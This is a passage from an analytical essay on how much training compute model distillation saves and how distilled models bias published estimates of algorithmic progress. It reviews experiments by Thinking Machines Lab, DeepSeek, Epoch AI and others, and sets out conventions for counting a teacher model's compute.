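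This means on-policy distillation uses about 9 times less compute if the teacher's answers already exist, and about 30 times less if the developer has to generate them. Measuring in GPU hours instead roughly doubles the 9-fold saving, to about 18-fold according to Thinking Machines Lab, because chips can process the grading efficiently in parallel.

The 9- to 30-fold range shows that the distillation factor depends heavily on how the student learns, so a follower who can buy only the teacher's answers may save less. The range isn't an estimate of the factor itself, because both methods use a teacher.

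Another experiment by Thinking Machines Lab comes closer to the ideal design. The lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, then used the resulting model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base. The student reached the teacher's level on AIME in fewer than 10 steps, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. Each distillation step also took less compute because it could use fewer and shorter answers. Altogether, distillation took 50 to 100 times less compute than reinforcement learning had.

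These conditions favoured distillation. The teacher was a refined version of a model identical to the student, so the student could already produce the kind of answers it had to learn. In the experiment with the 400,000 prompts, where teacher and student differed more, Thinking Machines Lab needed much larger batches. Both runs also used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The 50- to 100-fold saving is good evidence that copying a strategy can take far less compute than finding it, but distilling a larger model into a smaller one may not always save as much.

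### The share of total training compute

Even a very large saving in post-training may barely reduce total training compute. Pre-training Qwen3-8B took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that Alibaba's reinforcement learning run used about as much compute as fine-tuning on 2 million prompts, which would be 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or less than a thousandth of the pre-training compute. That estimate is uncertain, but even if every GPU had run continuously at 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, the run's 17,920 GPU hours would come to less than 4% of the pre-training compute.

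The distillation factor for the model's whole training is therefore barely above 1 if the developer could have reached the same score with reinforcement learning. The factor would be higher for models whose developers spend a larger share of their compute on reinforcement learning.

If reinforcement learning cannot reach the student's score, the developer would need a larger base model or one trained for longer. The saving then applies to pre-training too. DeepSeek's two 32B models offer a way to estimate it, because their base model was the same and their scores differ. Epoch AI found that, among models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rises by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in training compute. R1's student scored 7.1 points higher than the model without a teacher. At that rate, matching it would require

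10^(7.1 / 12) ≈ 3.9

times as much compute. The estimate is crude, and probably low. The models with the most compute may also have had better methods, in which case compute alone would add fewer than 12 points. At 8 points per tenfold increase, the factor would be 7.7.

This several-fold factor is the relevant one for estimates of algorithmic progress, because researchers compare models by the compute used in their whole training run. The 10-fold and 50-fold savings apply only to an additional stage of training.

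### Pre-training with and without a teacher

The experiments described so far used models that had already completed pre-training. A teacher can also supply probabilities during pre-training, as Google's did for Gemma 3. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied when this saves compute. They trained teachers and students of various sizes, from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on varying amounts of English web text, up to 512 billion tokens. They then fitted formulas that predict a student's loss, or its error in predicting the next token.

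For ordinary training, they use

L(N, D) = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (D does not stand for the distillation factor here). E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The term with N shrinks as the model grows, and the term with D shrinks as it sees more text. For a model of fixed size, even unlimited text leaves the error due to its size.

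A teacher helps a student approach this limit with less text. But Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation cannot bring the loss below what ordinary training achieves if both methods have enough data or compute. For a given student, distillation is more efficient, with a distillation factor above 1, only up to a certain budget, which increases with the student's size. At larger budgets, ordinary training eventually becomes the better choice.

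They also found that distillation can save compute if a suitable teacher already exists or will serve many students, but that a developer that would have to train a teacher for a single student does better to spend all the compute on ordinary training. A follower that learns from a rival's finished model already has a teacher. A leader that distils its own flagship into several small products usually does too, since it would have trained the flagship anyway.

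These results help explain conflicting reports. Busbridge and colleagues note that distillation during pre-training produced better models in Google's Gemma and Gemini families and in Apple's models, while another group found that it produced worse ones. Both findings can be correct if the factor depends on the student's size, its budget and the teacher.

The result doesn't necessarily extend to reasoning models, though. Busbridge and colleagues trained students on a teacher's probabilities for web text and measured how well the students predicted such text. R1's students learned from long worked solutions, which are rare in ordinary web text. The limit on how much a teacher can improve next-token prediction may therefore not apply to math benchmark scores. The experiments were also far smaller than the training runs of some commercial models, such as Qwen3-8B, which was trained on 36 trillion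 tokens.

### Looser estimates from finished models

Older claims about distillation often give the share of the teacher's performance that a student keeps. DistilBERT, a 2019 compressed version of Google's language model BERT, kept about 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters. A figure like this doesn't give a distillation factor, because that requires comparing models of equal capability. The last few per cent of a score can take a large share of the compute, so much of a student's saving may come from its slightly lower performance rather than from distillation.

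In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI compared the pre-training compute of models distilled from R1 with that of other models. To match the distilled models' scores on GPQA Diamond, the other models needed several times as much compute. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they needed several orders of magnitude more. Epoch AI finds it suspicious that the savings differ so much and warns against relying on particular benchmarks.

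One reason for the difference may be that much of the apparent saving on MATH comes from learning to reason at length, which reinforcement learning can also teach. In the Qwen Team's evaluation, Alibaba's ordinary assistant built on the 32B base scored 84.6% on MATH-500, a selection of MATH problems, and 49.5% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek trained two models from the same base. The one trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher scored 91.6% and 55.0%, and the one distilled from R1 scored 94.3% and 62.1%. If the two developers' tests are comparable, reinforcement learning achieved about 70% of distillation's improvement over the assistant on MATH-500, but only about 45% on GPQA Diamond.

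DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on samples, so R1's students learned from text alone. Epoch AI describes them differently, as having had access to the teacher's token probabilities. Training on text alone makes the result more relevant to followers, because anyone who can obtain a teacher's written reasoning could use the same method. The amount of text was also small. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 samples contained about 4 billion tokens, roughly 1/9,000 of the text used to pre-train Qwen3.

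Epoch AI examined Olmo 3, an open model, to see whether the savings extend beyond a few benchmarks. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on 6 times fewer tokens. For models of equal size, training compute is proportional to the number of training tokens (by the formula C = 6ND), so Olmo 3 used about 6 times less compute. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the 6-fold saving as an upper bound on distillation's contribution.

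That reading assumes that the competing models had no teachers. If they had teachers, as Alibaba's small Qwen3 models did, the comparison measures how much better one distilled model's recipe was than another's, and the full benefit of having a teacher could be more than 6-fold. This makes Olmo 3 weaker evidence for an upper limit than it appears.

OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI takes to be distilled from larger ones, provide another clue. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the originals, yet people who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But having fewer parameters mainly reduces the compute needed to run a model. Training a smaller model on more text can take just as much compute as training the larger one.

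Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this patchy evidence that distillation can make training several times more compute-efficient across a broad range of tasks, and much more for narrow skills. It doubts that the broad saving reaches a factor of 10. The estimate of about 4 from DeepSeek's two 32B models fits this conclusion, but it rests on a single benchmark and on some of the same models as Epoch AI's evidence. The factor of 4 in the invented example is a reasonable guess for a broad capability, but the evidence would also fit 2 or 8.

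### Small students and narrow gains

The savings shrink when the student is too small. The 32B student distilled from R1 scores 94.3% on MATH-500, and the 1.5B student still scores 83.9%. But the smaller student's score drops from 62.1% to 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and from 57.2% to 16.9% on LiveCodeBench. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of capabilities.

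A student's performance depends on more than its size. R1's 70-billion-parameter student, built on Meta's Llama, scored 70.0% on AIME 2024, slightly below the 32B student built on Qwen2.5. The mathematics and code in the base model's earlier training probably matter here, and comparing students only by parameter count would leave them out.

The gains can also be narrow. The Qwen Team's tables compare R1, its 32B student, and Alibaba's ordinary assistant, which was built on the same base as the student, on the same benchmarks.

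| Benchmark | What it tests | Ordinary assistant (32B) | R1's student (32B) | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 18.8% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| AIME 2025 | The next year's competition | 12.8% | 49.6% | 70.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 49.5% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveBench | A mixture of tasks | 50.0% | 45.6% | 71.6% |
| Arena-Hard | Answers to open-ended requests | 74.5% | 60.8% | 92.3% |
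| Multi-IF | Following instructions in several languages | 63.2% | 31.3% | 67.7% |

On AIME 2024, the student came within 8 points of R1. On AIME 2025, which took place after R1's release, it was 20 points behind. Using only the 2024 scores would therefore inflate the distillation factor. On the last three benchmarks, the student did worse than the ordinary assistant, which shows that copying R1's reasoning didn't transfer R1's general usefulness. This doesn't prove that distillation damaged these skills, because the assistant had received general training that the student lacked.

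Alibaba's own small models avoided most of these weaknesses. Qwen3-14B, with less than half as many parameters as R1's student, scored 70.4% on AIME 2025, 71.3% on LiveBench and 74.8% on Multi-IF. Alibaba distilled it from larger Qwen3 models in both their reasoning and ordinary modes, and graded the small model's own attempts. Qwen3-14B also began from a newer base, so we can't credit the improvement to the distillation method alone. But the narrowness of R1's students seems to result from what DeepSeek taught them and how, and other developers can avoid it with some additional compute.

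Facts are harder to transfer than ways of reasoning. A student learns a fact from a teacher's text only if the text contains it, while a general method for solving equations can appear in thousands of examples. Thinking Machines Lab's work on an assistant for its own company documents illustrates the difference. Qwen3-8B initially answered 18% of questions about the documents correctly. Training on a mixture of the documents and chat data raised this to 36%, but reduced the model's score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised that score to 83%. The share of document questions answered correctly also rose, to 41%, but the original model had never seen the documents, so the facts must have come from the earlier training.

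A high-scoring teacher may also have little to teach a student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that on-policy distillation succeeds only when the teacher and student have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher offers capabilities beyond what the student has already seen in training. In pre-training, Busbridge and colleagues also found that a student gets worse when its teacher becomes too strong for it. Such a teacher's probabilities are harder for the student to reproduce, which they attribute to a difference in what the two models can learn that is only partly due to size. A better frontier model therefore doesn't automatically raise the distillation factor for every follower.

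A student model may still need reinforcement learning even if its teacher is well matched. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that reasoning well in many different environments typically requires large-scale trial and error by the model itself. DeepSeek left reinforcement learning out of the training of R1's students and expected that adding it would improve them substantially. A follower could therefore exceed those students' scores, but it would need to use more of its own compute.

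### Imitation before and after reasoning models

Thinking Machines Lab cites *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) for the warning that a student can copy its teacher's confident style without its accuracy. If the warning is right, part of the apparent saving in compute is illusory.

The results with R1 show that this conclusion doesn't hold for every skill. R1's students improved greatly on AIME problems, whose numerical answers are either right or wrong, so a confident tone doesn't help. The students learned from worked solutions as well as final answers, and they started from base models that were already good at mathematics. A later student with a newer teacher and a newer base model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, reached 86% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.5% for R1's original 7B student.

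The warning still applies to factual recall and to open-ended work that is hard to check.

### What each result measures

The results below use different units, and several compare one form of distillation with another. Only those that include a baseline trained without a teacher are direct evidence about the distillation factor.

| Evidence | Result | What it measures | Baseline without a teacher? |
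|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's two 32B models | 72.6% against 47.0% on AIME 2024 | Scores only; about 4× in compute if converted through GPQA Diamond | Yes, after shared pre-training |
| Qwen3-8B, on-policy distillation against reinforcement learning | About 10× less, with higher scores | GPU hours, post-training only | No, both runs began from a distilled model |
| Thinking Machines Lab, on-policy distillation against more fine-tuning | 9–30× less | Compute, partly extrapolated | No, both methods use a teacher |
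| Thinking Machines Lab, distillation back into the same base | 50–100× less | Compute, post-training only | Yes |
| Busbridge and colleagues | A saving up to a budget that grows with student size | Compute and prediction error in pre-training | Yes |
| Epoch AI on R1's students | Several times less on GPQA Diamond, orders of magnitude less on MATH | Pre-training compute | Only by comparison with other models |
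| Olmo 3 | 6× fewer | Tokens, for the whole recipe | Uncertain |
| OpenAI's mini models | Perhaps several times fewer | Parameters, inferred from speed | No |
| DistilBERT | 40% fewer, with about 97% of the performance | Parameters | No |

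## Estimates of algorithmic progress with and without distilled models

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 1.6× to about 60× a year, but they cover different periods and use different methods and measures of capability. Comparing a high estimate that includes distilled models with a low one that excludes them therefore reveals little about the effect of distillation. Repeating one analysis with and without the distilled models is more useful. When Ho and colleagues did this, their estimate hardly changed.

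### The older estimate of 3× a year

The best-known figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They related each model's performance to its parameter count, training data size and release date, and treated any improvement over time that parameters and data did not explain as algorithmic progress. By this measure, the pre-training compute needed to reach a given performance fell by about 3× a year. They estimated a gain of about 22,000× over the whole period. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues later tried to account for this gain by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

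The analysis assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time, which Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, now considers "clearly false". With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5× to 64× a year.

Distillation can have contributed only a little to this figure, because for most of the period developers couldn't yet train on the output of capable chatbots. Subtracting 3× from later estimates still wouldn't isolate the effect of distillation, because those estimates also include gains from post-training, including reasoning, which the 2024 paper left out.

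### How the 6× estimate comes about

In 2025, Ho and colleagues fitted the equation C_m = k log F_m + b. They had enough data to estimate the slope k for three families of Meta's models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average slope was 0.168.

They then followed b, the quality of the recipe, among the models that were the most capable at their release, leaving out those known to be distilled. It rose by 0.297 a year, which gives

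exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9

or about 6× a year. They then repeated the analysis with distilled models included. This let them add a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which lowered the average slope slightly. The estimate came out at about 5×.

| Family used for the slope | k | Yearly rate without known distilled models | Yearly rate with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2–10×) | 5× (3–10×) |
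| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10×) | 3× (2–7×) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50×) | 20× (8–40×) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | Not used | 8× (4–20×) |
| Average slope | 0.168, or 0.1625 with Qwen | 6× | 5× |

The choice of model family affects the estimate far more than the choice to include distilled models. The flat slope of LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×, while the steeper slope of LLaMA 2 gives 4×, so the estimate for the whole field depends on just twelve models.

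Other choices affect the estimate by similar amounts. Ho and colleagues also fitted a line to all the models with known compute, regardless of recipe, which gave a slope of 0.22 and a rate of only 2.7× a year. They expect this slope to be too steep because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope includes some of the effect of the methods. A regression that estimated the effects of compute and release date together gave 20× a year, with an interval from 7× to 40×, but the two effects are hard to separate for the same reason.

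### Why including distilled models changed so little

The estimate must have fallen from 6× to 5× because b rose more slowly in the larger dataset. The new Qwen family made the average slope flatter, which raises the estimate, and would have brought it to 6.2× if b had still risen by 0.297 a year. Ho and colleagues give the rise in b as 0.3, but a rate of 5× implies about 0.26, which also rounds to 0.3. One or two models could easily account for the difference between 0.297 and 0.26.

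The main estimate also includes only models that were the most capable at their release. Most distilled models are smaller and weaker than their teachers, so they seldom enter this group even when the dataset includes them. Distillation should therefore affect the estimate only weakly.

Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the highest b at each date. This is a more demanding test, because a student that does well with little compute has a high b even if it is far from the frontier. With the LLaMA slope, including distilled models raised the rate from 8× to 9×. With the LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 slopes, the rate stayed at 4× and 30× respectively. This is the paper's best evidence that the result doesn't depend on known distilled models.

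Comparing the two estimates still gives weak evidence about distillation, because both samples may include models with undisclosed teachers. If half of the recent models in each sample had one, both estimates would overstate how much methods had improved, and the comparison would not reveal it.

The uncertainty is also too large to rule out a substantial effect. As in the earlier example, a distillation factor that rose from 1 to 4 over two years would double the measured yearly rate. At a slope of 0.168, that doubling corresponds to an extra rise in b of 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 a year. With distilled models included, the 95% interval for the rise in b runs from 0.0 to 0.5, so an effect of 0.12 could easily go unnoticed.

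### Matching models directly

As a check, Ho and colleagues looked within ten overlapping bands of the capability scale for models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute. The yearly fall in compute ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. The two fastest bands, at 300× and 400×, lie next to each other and share many models, as do the two slowest, both at 2×.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much capability rose among models with about the same training compute, and found a median of 0.4 units a year. At a slope of 0.168, this means the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about 11× a year, which is close to the other median. The results behind both medians are very scattered, and Ho and colleagues trust them less than the 6× estimate.

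This approach can go wrong, as a comparison of two frontier models shows. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5¹², or more than 200 million, over a year. But the difference between the two models mainly reflects different practices at the two companies, and OpenAI did not need to discover anything in that month to achieve it.

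### The estimates of 16× and 60×

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses the same direct approach on models from 2023 to 2025 and deliberately keeps the distilled ones. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. He set a threshold every five points on the index and fitted a separate line for each threshold.

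The results varied widely by threshold. The compute needed to reach 20 points fell by 8.6× a year, and that for 25 points fell by 210×. For 45 points, the fitted line gave 30,000×. Scher averaged the slopes on a logarithmic scale, weighting each threshold by how reliable he judged it, and got 57×, which the title rounds to 60×. The median across thresholds was 16×. His overall guess for the following year was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

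The higher figure depends heavily on the 45-point threshold. Without it, the same weighting gives about 25×. The line for that threshold covers only seven months and begins with Grok 3, which took a great deal of compute to train. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the compute, according to the estimates Scher used. The median is the safer summary because it stays at about 16× when the threshold is removed.

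A commenter on the post objected that the result depended largely on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had both needed unusually large amounts of compute for what they could do. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The commenter withdrew the claim, but still considered the drop in the average large for the removal of two models.

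The reader had also suggested distinguishing between catching up with an efficient developer's model, which requires good methods, and catching up with an inefficient developer's model, which may require only ordinary ones. The distinction would be useful. Distillation makes the second kind of catching up look even faster, because the student's low compute is compared with a starting point that was too high.

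Missing data may have a similar effect. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and may have used less compute than Grok 3, but Scher left it out because he had no good estimate of its compute. Starting from o1 would have made the line less steep. But poor compute estimates in general do not seem to explain the fast rates. When Scher kept only the models whose compute Epoch AI was confident about, he got a weighted average of 47× and a median of 13×.

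None of these checks isolates the effect of distillation. Scher's median of 16× is close to the 10× that Ho and colleagues found by the direct method, given how scattered both sets of results are. The two estimates also use different capability indices and cover different periods, so the gap between them doesn't measure the distillation factor.

A rough calculation shows how much distillation could matter. For the 35-point threshold, Scher's line runs from January to September 2025 and falls by 26× a year. If the first model had no teacher and the last had a distillation factor of 4, the rate without distillation would be about 3× a year. The line for 20 points covers more than two years, so the same assumption lowers its rate only from 8.6× to about 4.7× a year.

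### The forecast for September 2026

Scher attached a testable forecast to his estimate. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, had scored 65.9 on the index after training with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. He predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least training compute used by any model scoring at least 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much. His 80% interval ran from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The reader who had criticised the method predicted 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold fall, so the two hardly disagreed on this question.

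The date has passed, but the forecast cannot be checked against the current version of the index. Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3 in September 2026, and at the end of that month the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. So no model had reached 65 on the new scale, even though some were far more capable than the one Scher started from. A fair test would require either running recent small models on the 2025 version or finding out what DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scores on the new one. It would also require reliable compute estimates for the candidates.

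The 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP in the central forecast would be enough to train a model with 3 billion active parameters on about 10.6 trillion tokens, less than a third of the text Alibaba used to pre-train Qwen3.

Even a clear result would have been weak evidence about which estimate of progress is right. At 6× a year, the lowest-compute model would have used 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and at 60× it would have used 6.3 × 10²². Both figures are well inside Scher's interval. The lowest-compute model might also have been distilled from a much larger one, in which case the forecast could have come true without much improvement in methods.

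### Gains that grow with scale

Distillation is one of several explanations for the high estimates. Another is that some innovations save more compute in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models, with at most 29 million parameters, and removing improvements one at a time. Most of the individual changes saved less than 2×. Together, the improvements they tested gave 7.9×, compared with 21.7× if the separate gains had multiplied.

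They then compared how transformers and the older LSTM design improved with compute, and extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2023. They estimate that, at that scale, switching to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, and better balancing the number of parameters with the amount of training data reduced it by another factor of 3.7. With the smaller improvements included, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 is 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year. The first two changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

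These experiments use no teacher model, so rapid progress is possible without distillation. But the extrapolation is very long, and the total depends on how well Gundlach and colleagues measured the scaling of small LSTMs.

Scale-dependent gains also explain frontier progress better than catch-up. A developer that matches an old model with less compute is using a smaller training run, where these innovations save less. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at perhaps 20× over the whole period, or about 1.3× a year. Followers now train at much larger scales, but nearly all of them already use transformers, so something else must account for most of the recent fall in the compute they need. Better data and distillation are the obvious candidates.

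### Better training data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that compute does not explain, because most of it comes from better data. Ho finds this plausible in his essay for Epoch AI. He compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency improved 10× a year, the newer model would be about a million times as efficient, and the changes to its architecture do not look large enough to explain that.

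Patel and Han tested the claim by experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), the newest estimate. They combined model recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They then trained small models on the combinations, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and measured their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest data reduced the compute needed by 12× compared with 2019 data, while the newest model recipe reduced it by 3.7×.

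When both changed together, the saving was 1.57× a year. Over six years that is about 15×, much less than the 44× from multiplying the two gains. Patel and Han did not study synthetic data, and most of the datasets they compared were filtered in different ways from the same web crawl. Their result is therefore closer than most to a rate without distillation.

Distillation may not explain the whole gap between 1.57× and Scher's figures. The experiment left out post-training and used far less compute than commercial models do. Patel and Han suspect they missed gains that appear only at larger scales. They also point out a bias in the other direction, since careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text.

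Better data and distillation overlap, because when a stronger model writes the training text, the same compute saving counts as both. Ho considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's argument, but is not convinced that the argument works quantitatively, because studies that try to exclude both still find fast progress. One example is the 6× estimate from Ho and colleagues, though their sample may still have included models distilled from undisclosed teachers.

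### Which developers use how much compute

Estimates from finished models can also be biased because developers with different budgets use different methods. The researcher Parker Whitfill has shown that this bias can go in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most compute, a regression attributes some of the methods' benefit to compute and underestimates progress. It overestimates progress if those developers use less compute than others. Ho notes that Whitfill's argument implies growth might be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 paper's estimate.

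Distillation is one possible cause of this pattern. Developers with the least compute have the most to gain from a stronger model's output, so the recipes that look efficient tend to come from developers with low budgets. Part of what Whitfill describes as selection could therefore be distillation, and correcting for both separately would count some of the effect twice.

Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency that release date does not explain. Even among models from the same developer, and after adjusting for release period, the model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as the one at the 10th. Anyone who fits a trend line to a handful of record-setting models can easily mistake such differences for progress, especially if the most efficient model was released last.

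This problem affects their estimate of shared progress less, because that estimate compares whole periods. Methods available across the field improved by 7.5× between the first and last periods of their sample, or about 3.5× a year measured between the periods' midpoints. The sample includes distilled models, though a lasting advantage from a good teacher counts toward the developer's own constant, not shared progress.

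The reported 50-fold fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed low score is a good example of how distillation can exaggerate algorithmic progress. The series starts with Google's Flan-UL2, at 10²³·¹ FLOP, and ends with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at 10²¹·⁴. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting parameters out of a larger model and retraining the rest with the larger model as the teacher. For a model with 4 billion parameters, 10²¹·⁴ FLOP is enough to train on only about 100 billion tokens. The figure covers this retraining but not the compute used to train the parent model. If that compute were included, the fall would be much smaller.

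### Benchmark tuning and longer reasoning

If newer models are better prepared for the tests, their scores exaggerate progress. Ho and colleagues tested for this by estimating each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks on which a major developer had published results and once from benchmarks on which none had. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, to keep the two sets similar in difficulty.

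Models scored 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks. The difference was not statistically significant and equals less than three months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. But at a slope of 0.168, it looks like a twofold saving in compute. The test also averages over all models, so distilled models could be more closely tuned to benchmarks than the rest without changing that average much.

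Models that reason longer before answering also appear to need less training compute. Epoch AI estimates the gain from the first reasoning models at roughly 10× on GPQA and MATH. If the first model in a two-year series did not reason and the last one did, this gain would multiply the measured yearly rate of progress by about 3.2.

The critic of Scher's post also raised this point. Scher prefers to treat reasoning as an ordinary algorithmic improvement, like the transformer, though he accepts that the comparison may be unfair if the newer model uses far more compute to answer. A follower can acquire reasoning skill by distillation or by its own reinforcement learning, so this explanation also overlaps with distillation. Mertens and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding reasoning models.

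### The estimates compared

Ho's personal best guess, in his essay for Epoch AI, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He reached this judgement after reviewing several of the studies below, whereas the other figures come from fits to finished models or from experiments.

| Estimate | Period | Treatment of distilled models | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 2012–2023 | Mostly predates training on chatbots' output | 3× (1.5–64×) |
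| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | Models up to 2025 | Known ones left out | 6× (1–50×) |
| Ho and colleagues, wider sample | Models up to 2025 | Included | 5× |
| Ho and colleagues, direct matching | Models up to 2025 | Not stated | 10× median (2–400×) |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Included on purpose | 16× median, 57× weighted average |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | Late 2022 to early 2025 | Included, but lasting advantages count toward the developer | About 3.5× |
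| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | No teacher in the experiments | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Synthetic data not studied | 1.57× (1.49–1.65×) |
| Anson Ho's personal best guess | Recent years | No separate correction | 10× (2–50×) |

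## How to count the teacher's compute

Researchers who keep distilled models in their data and researchers who drop them have one thing in common: they count only the student's own training run. Another option is to keep the student and add what its teacher cost. Epoch AI divides the cost of a distilled model into three parts: training the student, running the teacher to produce training signals, and training the teacher in the first place. As a formula:

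C_total = 6 · N_s · D_s + 2 · N_t · G + w · C_t

N_s is the student's number of active parameters, and D_s is the number of tokens it trains on. N_t is the teacher's number of active parameters, and G is the number of tokens the teacher generates or scores for the student. C_t is the compute used to train the teacher, and w is the share of C_t, from 0 to 1, that the researcher counts toward the student's compute.

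### What it costs to run the teacher

The middle term, G, is often tiny. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, and generating about 4 billion tokens for its students took roughly 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of a percent of the compute Alibaba used to pre-train the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek turned into one of those students. The true figure is somewhat higher, because G should include answers the developer threw away.

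Running the teacher takes far more compute if it supplies probabilities throughout pre-training. It then processes every token that the student trains on, so the ratio of its compute to the student's training compute is 2N_t / 6N_s. For example, running a teacher with 22 billion active parameters takes about 2.4 times as much compute as training a student with 3 billion. Generating large amounts of synthetic text can also take substantial compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training the model, though it calls phi-4 an extreme case.

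### Three ways to charge for the teacher's training

With w = 0, the total is the compute a follower needs now that the teacher exists. This works for measuring catch-up progress but exaggerates how much methods have improved.

Dividing C_t among all the teacher's students gives each an equal share. The shares add up to the compute the developer actually used on the teacher, so this convention suits questions about the total compute behind a product family. But when the first student appears, nobody knows how many there will be. Each new student lowers the share assigned to the earlier ones, even though those models haven't changed. For an open model, the number of students has no real limit. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that the Hugging Face model hub listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama at the end of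 2024. If a teacher had that many students, each one's share would be close to zero.

With w = 1, the total is the compute needed to make one student from scratch, including its teacher. If several students share a teacher, adding their totals counts the teacher's compute several times. The count also has no natural stopping point, because the teacher may have had teachers of its own.

Counting all of the teacher's compute also doesn't measure how much compute the student would have needed without a teacher. In the invented example from earlier, an older model took 10²⁵ FLOP, the student took 10²⁴ and the distillation factor was 4. A developer with no teacher would train the student directly, using 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, rather than train a teacher for a single student. Better methods had therefore reduced the compute requirement by a factor of 2.5. But if the older model was the teacher and all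 of its compute is counted, the student's total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the requirement seems to have risen slightly.

Estimating frontier progress therefore requires multiplying the student's own compute by the distillation factor, rather than adding teacher compute to it. A share of w = 0.3 would happen to give the same answer here, but an accounting rule would produce that value only by luck. The three conventions are useful for questions about cost, but none of them separates the teacher's contribution from that of better methods.

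### Two Alibaba models compared

The estimate of 60× a year came with a check on two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The older, Qwen2.5-72B, has 72 billion parameters, and Alibaba pre-trained it on 18 trillion tokens (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024). By C = 6ND, pre-training took 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same report says the assistant version of Qwen2.5-72B matched a Meta model with about six times as many parameters, so it was efficient for its time.

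The newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Alibaba pre-trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 12 times less. (The original check used slightly higher figures for both models and got 11.)

*Qwen3 Technical Report* confirms that the newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had a teacher. Alibaba gave its largest Qwen3 models the full four-stage post-training and distilled six smaller ones, including this one, from larger models. The report names two teachers for the on-policy phase, the flagship Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B, but doesn't specify which taught which student. The flagship has 22 billion active parameters and took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train. Qwen3-32B has fewer parameters in total but uses all of them for every token, so it took more, 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

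| Share of the teacher's training charged | Saving if the flagship was the teacher | Saving if Qwen3-32B was the teacher | Saving if both were |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12× | 12× | 12× |
| One sixth | 5.4× | 4.3× | 3.0× |
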